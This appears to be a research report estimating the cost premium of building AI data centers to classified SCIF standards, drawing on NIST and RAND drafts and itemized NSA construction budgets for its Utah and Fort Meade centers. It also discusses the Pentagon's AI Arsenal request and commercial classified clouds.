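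IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that building security in from the start is simpler and more cost-effective than adding it later. With the 60% surcharge that IIT Research Institute estimated for an existing building, the $11 million shield would cost about $17.5 million. Shutting down the data center to install it could cost even more. At $25 million per megawatt, the computers and other technology cost $500 million. Spread over four years, the period IFP uses for AI hardware, that comes to about $31 million for three idle months. Installing the steel at the start is cheaper on average if the chance of needing it later is above roughly 23%. A company that could schedule the work between two generations of GPUs would lose less by waiting.

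### What NIST and RAND say about buildings

Guo and Tomlinson's paper contains no construction rules that could be used to estimate a cost premium. It is a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's technical standards agency, numbered SP 800-239 and open for comment from July to September 2026. It covers the computing environment of an AI data center. A separate initiative is to cover the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls and the staff.

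That separate work might borrow from the SL5 draft. A workshop agenda from NIST (2026) lists talks on the SL5 draft, a standard from the research organization RAND for the less demanding Security Level 3, and a data center security framework from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A place on the agenda does not mean that any of these will become a rule.

The levels come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report. It defines each level by the attacker a company could withstand, from amateurs at Level 1 to the most capable states at Level 5. This doesn't determine how many square feet need shielding, so two quite different buildings could both reach Level 5, assuming it can be reached at all.

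RAND has since proposed a type of data center that might keep the boundary small. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes purpose-built Level 5 sites that run finished models but don't train them. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. The software is fixed, and few people may enter. RAND recommends these sites for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects, and says builders could start now with proven technology. The paper's summary does not include a price.

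Only one of these proposals gives a dollar figure. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo says that building full-scale Level 5 facilities would require "tens of billions in funding". Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND report, wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Defense and Energy Departments to start with a feasibility study that considers converting existing sites. Small pilot facilities for running models would come next, followed by the full-scale facilities, which would be owned by the government and operated with private partners, like the national laboratories.

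The $20 billion can't be treated as the added cost of building a SCIF, because Nevo doesn't say how many megawatts the program would include or how much of the money is for protection. At JLL's prices, an ordinary AI data center costs about $36 million per megawatt including computers, so $20 billion would buy roughly 550 megawatts without any special security.

### Building to the standard without an accreditation

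A facility becomes a SCIF only when the government accredits it, which means giving permission to handle SCI there. To get accreditation, a company needs a government sponsor, normally an agency that wants SCI work done at the site. Adamo Security warns that a company that starts construction without an accrediting official's approval is building "on risk". The government has no obligation to accredit the finished facility, even if it meets every standard.

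A SCIF can also lose its accreditation without any physical change to the building. Under ODNI's 2010 standards, a SCIF that lost its accreditation less than a year ago can regain it once under the rules that previously applied to it, provided someone has continuously controlled the space at the Secret level or higher.

Steel and gypsum board cost the same with or without a government sponsor. A company without one may save on security labor, since nobody can order it to hire surveillance technicians, and it avoids the wait for accreditation. But it loses the advice of the TEMPEST authority, who works for the government, can see classified information about threats, and decides whether a SCIF needs a shield. Without that advice, the company might spend $11 million on unnecessary steel or leave out steel that it needs.

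The SL5 draft makes the company's chief security officer or site security manager the accrediting authority. On a government project, an outside official has to approve the site security manager's construction security plan. Under the draft, one employee could both write and approve the plan. Thiergart and colleagues ask in their appendix whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

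Converting a commercial data center might also prove costly if the company later wins classified work. Armag's *How to “SCIF” a Modular Data Center* warns that there may be no record of who built a commercial unit or where the materials came from, so the accrediting official may want a search for listening devices. The owner often has to remove the walls to add shielding, and accreditation still isn't guaranteed. Armag sells secure modular buildings, and it gives no prices to support its claim that buying a new unit is often as cheap as converting an old one. Missing records are a real problem, though, and fairly cheap to avoid. A company that expects to seek accreditation could look for a sponsor before construction, use eligible workers in the halls and document the materials.

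### Rules for people and paper

Much of ICD 705 is meant to stop people from overhearing conversations or from reading or removing documents, which makes more sense for an office than for a data hall. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and IAPS points out that nobody can memorize them or read them aloud. On this view, the builder should leave out the speech protections and spend the money on protecting data.

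The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) supports part of this argument. It finds that widely used security standards weren't designed for AI training, and it recommends starting from a proven standard and adding an *overlay*, a list of changes for AI. It also finds that data center standards rarely call for enough protection against stray signals except at classified sites, which is a reason to borrow from the SCIF rules as well as to trim them.

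Thiergart and colleagues take a similar approach. They say SL5 may need an updated ICD 705 with additions for AI data centers, and they propose controls that walls can't provide. One is a physical limit on how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave, which would slow down a thief already inside the building. They haven't chosen the limit, but at 1 megabit per second, copying a terabyte would take about 93 days.

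The objection is that a company choosing its own subset will leave gaps. Besides model weights, a data center holds encryption keys, which are tiny, and valuable training methods, which a researcher can explain in a conversation. RAND has a separate framework for protecting such "algorithmic insights", which lists 44 ways an attacker might get them. Physical measures also depend on one another. For example, an alarm is of little use if the guards are half an hour away.

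The draft doesn't give much guidance on what to leave out. Which requirements a company should keep depends on whether it mainly wants to prevent theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage, theft of research and misbehaving AI. The draft doesn't list the requirements for each case, so two companies could construct very different buildings and both claim to follow it. The person choosing would work for a company under pressure to keep up with its rivals, and both Nevo and IFP argue that this competition already leads AI companies to spend too little on security.

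The objection is stronger about who approves exceptions than about the exceptions themselves. As AFCEA points out, the SCIF rules already let officials adapt the countermeasures to each site. The rules also don't require acoustic doors where nobody discusses SCI. An outside reviewer could approve similar exceptions for a commercial data hall, as long as the offices and control rooms kept their soundproofing.

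Dropping the soundproofing also saves little. Even replacing all eight special doors on the hypothetical halls with ordinary ones would save at most $400,000, or 0.2% of the building's baseline cost. Dropping a welded steel shield would save 27 times as much, but the argument for adapting ICD 705 to machines applies least to shielding.

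## What classified data centers have cost

The National Security Agency has published itemized budgets for two large data centers planned as SCIFs, one in Utah and one at Fort Meade. Neither budget lists the SCIF premium separately, and their totals differ so much for other reasons that a premium would be hard to detect. Newer projects are much bigger, but their public budgets are less detailed.

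### The Utah Data Center

The Utah Data Center is at Camp Williams, a National Guard base south of Salt Lake City. Its technical load, the power available to the computers themselves, is 65 megawatts. The Department of Defense's *FY 2012 Military Construction Project Data* (2011) includes the agency's DD Form 1391 for the project, with a total of $1,529.5 million. It also includes a form with nearly identical headings for High Performance Computing Center 2, a 60-megawatt data center at Fort Meade.

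| Line on the form, in millions | Utah | Fort Meade |
|---|---|---|
| Modular building shells | $56.4 | $50.5 |
| Mechanical | $215.2 | $118.4 |
| Electrical | $648.8 | $225.0 |
| Building enhancements | $111.3 | $65.2 |
| Site preparation | $19.4 | $19.4 |
| Fire protection | $5.1 | $5.0 |
| Building security | $15.3 | $15.1 |
| Communications | $6.0 | $7.0 |
| Commissioning | $30.6 | $31.5 |
| General conditions | $31.5 | $30.6 |
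| Visitor and vehicle control | $18.2 | $12.2 |
| Primary electrical service | $23.5 | $28.6 |
| Site improvements and demolition | $6.5 | $7.4 |
| Water, sewer, gas and other general construction | $105.4 | $101.5 |
| Perimeter security | $26.8 | $21.7 |
| Construction security | $10.2 | $9.2 |
| **Construction cost** | $1,330.1 | $748.4 |
| Contingency | $66.5 | $37.4 |
| Government supervision | $79.6 | $44.8 |
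| Contractor's design | $53.2 | $29.9 |
| **Total** | $1,529.5 | $860.6 |
| Equipment and other items from other budgets | $192.0 | $112.0 |

At the Utah data center, the cost lines clearly for security are building security, perimeter security, construction security, and visitor and vehicle control. They total $70.5 million, or 5.3% of the construction cost. The SCIF work is probably in the "building enhancements" line, because the agency lists construction as a SCIF among the "enhancements to the building for IT and security". Including all $111.3 million of that line brings the total to $181.8 million, or 13.7%.

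The SCIF premium could be lower than 5.3% or higher than 13.7%. Much of the $70.5 million has little to do with SCI. It pays for things like vehicle inspection and protection against terrorists, which a sensitive military site might need anyway. A commercial data center would also have a fence and guards. The building enhancements also include IT work.

Some SCIF costs, however, may be in lines that don't mention security. Heavier doors could be counted under the building shells, and power filters under the electrical work. Time that workers lose at the gate raises the cost of nearly everything. The description of the enhancements may also be inexact, since the agency uses the same wording on its form for an $11.3 million building extension in Georgia.

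Site security requirements don't seem to have raised Utah's contingency rate, though the agency attributes the size of the contingency partly to them. The rate is about 5%, the same as for an ordinary accounting office in Texas in the Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2013 Budget Estimates* (2012).

The construction security line is $10.2 million, or 0.8% of the construction cost, which is small for a site of this size. It is worth about $19 million today, adjusted with Turner Construction's index. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers awarded the main construction contract in September 2010, and the agency later expected to finish in December 2013. Over those 39 months, $19 million would pay for about 30 guards and technicians at $90 an hour.

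The agency expected the project to provide 5,000 to 7,000 construction jobs, according to Nextgov's *Army awards $1.2 billion contract for NSA data center in Utah*. Even if only 1,000 workers were on site at a time, watching 9% of their work with one technician per worker would take 90 technicians. The agency therefore probably watched only a small part of the work, had each technician watch a whole crew, or paid for some of the surveillance from another budget. This supports the earlier conclusion that surveillance of every worker on an AI campus is unlikely.

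### From $1,020 to $15,300 per square foot

The agency entered every line on both forms as a lump sum, with no floor area. Nextgov gives the Corps' floor areas for Utah: 100,000 square feet of raised floor for servers and storage, 900,000 square feet of technical support space and offices, and 500,000 square feet of support facilities such as a substation and fuel storage.

The Fort Meade center has about 70,000 square feet of space for critical equipment, according to Timmons Group, the project's civil engineers. Kiewit, one of the builders, puts the whole center at about 570,000 square feet on its page *High Performance Computer Center (HPCC) 2*.

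| Area used as the denominator | Whole project, per sq ft | Security lines, per sq ft | Security lines and building enhancements, per sq ft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, raised floor | $15,300 | $705 | $1,820 |
| Utah, raised floor, technical support and offices | $1,530 | $71 | $182 |
| Utah, everything | $1,020 | $47 | $121 |
| Fort Meade, equipment space | $12,300 | $830 | $1,760 |
| Fort Meade, whole center | $1,510 | $102 | $217 |

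Counting all the space on the site, the Utah project cost $1,020 per square foot, close to the top of the popular range of $350 to $1,000. Counting only the raised floor makes the price per square foot 15 times as high.

The building enhancements cost $111 per square foot at Utah, not counting the support facilities, and $114 at Fort Meade. These figures are so close that the agency may have estimated this budget item from floor area, although the Fort Meade area is that of the finished building and might not match the 2011 plan.

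At 2014 prices, the enhancements would cost $120 to $125 per square foot. The Corps' cost model gives about $130 for the construction part of a very large unshielded SCIF. The agreement is encouraging but could be partly accidental, since the enhancements include IT and the model adds security labor separately. Both figures are also planners' estimates rather than the costs of finished buildings.

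### Two SCIFs with very different prices

The Fort Meade center has TEMPEST and HEMP protection, according to Kiewit. The agency's Utah form doesn't mention either, but neither does its Fort Meade form, so Utah may have them too. Fort Meade's security lines are 7.8% of its construction cost, or 16.5% with the building enhancements. These percentages are higher than Utah's because the rest of the building is cheaper. Per megawatt, Utah spends more on security:

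| Millions of dollars per megawatt | Utah | Fort Meade |
|---|---|---|
| Total on the form | $23.5 | $14.3 |
| Construction cost on the form | $20.5 | $12.5 |
| Main contract | $18.5 | $9.4 |
| Electrical | $10.0 | $3.8 |
| Mechanical | $3.3 | $2.0 |
| Building enhancements | $1.7 | $1.1 |
| Security lines | $1.1 | $1.0 |

Utah's construction cost is $582 million higher than Fort Meade's. Electrical work accounts for 73% of the difference, mechanical work for 17%, building enhancements for 8%, and security line items for 2%.

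Backup power probably explains part of the electrical gap. Kiewit lists 21 megawatts of backup from generators and uninterruptible power supplies at Fort Meade, about a third of the technical load. That could be enough for a supercomputer that can tolerate interruptions. At the Utah site, the agency wanted a separate substation for each critical uninterruptible power supply, as well as generators with pollution controls and their own fuel system. The agency doesn't say how many megawatts they would support.

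A smaller project, a generator building at Buckley Air Force Base in Colorado, gives a rough price for generators. The agency's 2012 request priced it at $25.2 million for up to 12.5 megawatts, or about $2 million per megawatt. If Utah's generators cover its whole technical load, the extra 44 megawatts would cost about $89 million at that price. The electrical gap is $424 million, so most of it must come from other things, such as batteries, substations and duplicate circuits. Utah's computer floors also had to hold 1,200 pounds per square foot, twice as much as Fort Meade's.

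Only the cheaper center is confirmed to have TEMPEST and HEMP protection, so these measures can't have made up most of its cost. Based on the earlier estimate for welded steel, converted to 2012 prices, a shield would cost about $10 million around a single-story equipment area of 70,000 square feet, or about $40 million around the entire center if it has two stories. Either would fit within the $65.2 million for building enhancements, though the agency may have counted the shield's cost under another line.

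### How reliable the forms are

The two forms are probably not independent evidence. The agency budgeted exactly $19,380,000 for site preparation in both Utah and Maryland, and the amounts for fire protection, building security and general construction differ by less than 4%. Two sites so far apart are unlikely to have needed such similar work, so the agency probably started from the Utah estimate and adjusted it for Fort Meade. If so, the similar security costs at the two sites are weak evidence of what security costs in general.

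The contracts came in below the estimates. Utah's was for $1.2 billion, 13% below the form's combined figure for construction and the contractor's design. Fort Meade's was for $564.7 million, according to Hensel Phelps (2013), which won it in a joint venture with Kiewit. That is 27% below the corresponding figure. Planners may have been cautious, bidders may have been short of work, or the agency may have given some of the work to other contractors. The contract prices also exclude any changes made after the award.

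The agency didn't update the Utah form to match the contract, and repeated every cost line in February 2012, almost a year and a half after the award. For Fort Meade, it kept the total at $860.6 million, but the yearly amounts it had requested or planned now added up to $761.2 million. The $860.6 million is therefore probably more than the agency spent.

Small changes in scope also affect the apparent cost of security. In the 2012 version of the Fort Meade form, the agency moved $5 million from visitor control to general construction and no longer mentioned a permanent visitor center. This lowered the security lines' share from 7.8% to 7.1%, with no change to the data center's walls or alarms. The agency also cut a line for equipment, furniture, and "IT & security fit-up", funded from other budgets, from $112 million to $40 million, but didn't say how much of either amount was for security.

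Both forms also leave out some design costs. The agency expected to pay another $60 million for Utah's design and $35 million for Fort Meade's from a separate planning budget. The $60 million for Utah is nearly as much as the combined cost of all the items on its form that are clearly for security.

### Whether a premium is visible against commercial prices

The natural comparison for these buildings is commercial data centers from 2010 to 2013. Adjusting JLL's 2026 forecast of $11.3 million per megawatt for the 87% rise in building costs since 2012 gives a rough commercial price of about $6 million per megawatt at 2012 prices.

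This baseline could easily be wrong by several million dollars. Prices for electrical equipment may have risen faster than the general index, which would make the true 2012 figure lower. Older data centers had less power per square foot, so each megawatt needed more floor space, which would make the figure higher. JLL's price is also for an average commercial design, without Utah's electrical system or military site works.

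A fairer comparison leaves out the site works, security lines and building enhancements. The rest of the main building cost $7.8 million per megawatt at Fort Meade and $15.3 million in Utah. These figures cover the shells, mechanical and electrical work, fire protection, communications, commissioning and general conditions.

On this basis, Fort Meade is $1.8 million per megawatt above the rough commercial price, and Utah is more than $9 million above it. Neither amount measures the SCIF premium, because both buildings had to be SCIFs and belonged to the same agency, yet Utah's ordinary parts cost nearly twice as much per megawatt as Fort Meade's. The $7.5 million difference is several times the premium that the Corps' model and the sum of the parts gave for a dense, shielded data center, even before adjusting those estimates back to 2012 prices.

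Fort Meade's contract price is an even less certain guide. At $9.4 million per megawatt, it is 56% above a commercial baseline of $6 million but 6% below one of $10 million, so a modest error in the baseline could make a large premium look like a discount.

In either budget, the building enhancements are the best indication of the premium, though far from a direct measurement. In 2026 prices, they cost about $3.2 million per megawatt at Utah and $2.0 million per megawatt at Fort Meade. Both figures would probably be lower for a denser AI data center.

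Comparing offices has the same problem. The 2012 request lists an NSA building at Fort Meade at $541.50 per square foot and the accounting office in Texas at $203.22. The NSA building costs 2.7 times as much per square foot and is presumably a SCIF, though the form doesn't identify it as one. But the agency planned it for equipment with high power and cooling demands, so the $338 difference per square foot includes the cost of meeting those demands, as well as the difference in construction prices between Maryland and Texas.

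### Oak Ridge's Government Computing Facility

The planned classified data center at Oak Ridge could eventually provide a better comparison because it is closer in density to a modern AI data center. It would have about 3,300 to 4,700 square feet per megawatt, compared with about 9,500 at Fort Meade and 15,400 at Utah, excluding Utah's support facilities. But Oak Ridge National Laboratory's public description does not include a cost.

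In the description, two separate data halls are on the upper floor of a two-story building, with mechanical and electrical areas below them. A three-story section next to it holds offices for operators, researchers and other staff. The laboratory says the facility will follow ICD 705, but doesn't say whether the SCIF boundary includes the mechanical and electrical areas.

Leaving those areas outside the SCIF is usually cheaper, but it could be awkward here because the floor of the data halls would become part of the perimeter, and most of the pipes and power cables would have to pass through it.

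Estimates for Oak Ridge based on Utah's budget depend heavily on the scaling method. Utah's security lines and building enhancements cost $182 per square foot, not counting the area of the support facilities. Applying that rate to Oak Ridge's 329,000 square feet and updating to 2026 prices gives about $112 million. Scaling the same costs by power gives about $520 million for 100 megawatts. Neither method suits every item, because some costs, such as that of a perimeter fence, depend on neither floor area nor power.

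### The Pentagon's AI Arsenal

The largest public plan for SCIF data centers is the AI Arsenal, for which the Pentagon requested $29.5 billion in fiscal year 2027. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026) describes a set of "hardened" data centers at multiple sites, all accredited as SCIFs. The request also covers the first GPUs and AI supercomputers for them.

The department doesn't divide the $29.5 billion between buildings and computers or say how many megawatts the money would buy. At JLL's prices, an ordinary AI data center costs about $36 million per megawatt including its technology, so $29.5 billion would buy roughly 810 megawatts. The Corps-based estimate for a shielded building adds a SCIF premium of $2.4 million per megawatt, which would reduce that to about 760. The difference is 6%, and a change in GPU prices could easily hide it.

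The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) also lists a larger figure, $46 billion, under "Sovereign AI Infrastructure". This includes the $29.5 billion, plus another $4.2 billion for equipment and $12.3 billion for operations, both for the Defense Information Systems Agency. The plan also covers computing centers abroad, portable computing units in containers, and facilities that contractors own and run. The $46 billion total is even less useful than the $29.5 billion for estimating a building premium.

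The construction cost may also stay hidden because the $29.5 billion is in a procurement account, which normally pays for equipment. The same overview requests $407 million for defense-wide military construction, all of it for homeland defense. If the AI data centers stay out of the military construction budget, the department may never publish an itemized DD Form 1391 for them like the one for Utah.

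A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop (*DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*) that the government would own this infrastructure and that other federal agencies would also benefit. All $29.5 billion depends on mandatory funding, which the administration wants Congress to approve through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority. The department requested nothing for the initiative in the ordinary annual budget.

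That funding looks unlikely. Novelly (2026) reported in *‘A terrible risk’* that in June 2026 Senate appropriators were already casting doubt on another defense reconciliation bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes the administration for moving important programs into one-time funding. It also notes that almost a year after Congress passed the previous reconciliation law, the government had committed only half of the money.

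The Senate Appropriations Committee did fund some of the requested programs by moving nearly $69 billion of the mandatory request into the annual budget, according to *Defense, 2027*, its summary of the bill. The bill provides $40.6 billion for new multiyear munitions contracts and $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile defense program. If both amounts are part of the $69 billion, about $19 billion is left, so the bill can't have moved the full $29.5 billion for the AI Arsenal, though it could have funded part of it.

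### Commercial clouds for classified work

Intelligence agencies can also rent AI computing from a company that runs it inside a SCIF. In July 2026, the AI cloud company CoreWeave and the defense contractor Leidos announced that they would offer this service together. CoreWeave will supply its AI platform, and Leidos will handle accreditation, secure design and cyber operations (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). The article gives no construction cost.

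If CoreWeave moves into already accredited data centers, it may have to build very little. The owner has already paid the premium and can recover it through rent. If the companies build new SCIFs, they can spread the cost over several agencies, provided those agencies will share the space. In both cases, the price an agency pays for an hour of GPU time would combine the costs of the building, chips, electricity and cleared staff.

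Amazon announced a plan in late 2025 to expand its AI capacity for government customers. An investment total for a cloud expansion normally includes servers and chips, so, like the AI Arsenal request, it can't show the premium for a building.

Amazon's newer offers are even less useful for estimating construction costs. In June 2026, it launched a cloud service for companies' Secret workloads and offered US intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits (Konkel 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*). The credits reduce what agencies pay to use computers, and the service for companies may not need a SCIF because it is for Secret data.
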